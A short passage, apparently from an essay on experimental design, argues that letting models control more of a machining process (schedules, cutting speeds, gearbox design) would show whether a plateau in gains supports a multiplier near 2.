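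If the gains level off, the experimenters could give the models more freedom. A model might stop improving after it has found the best schedule, then improve again once it can change cutting speeds, and again once it can redesign the gearbox. A plateau that remained with all these freedoms would be much stronger evidence for a multiplier near 2 than any result from a model that controls only the schedule.
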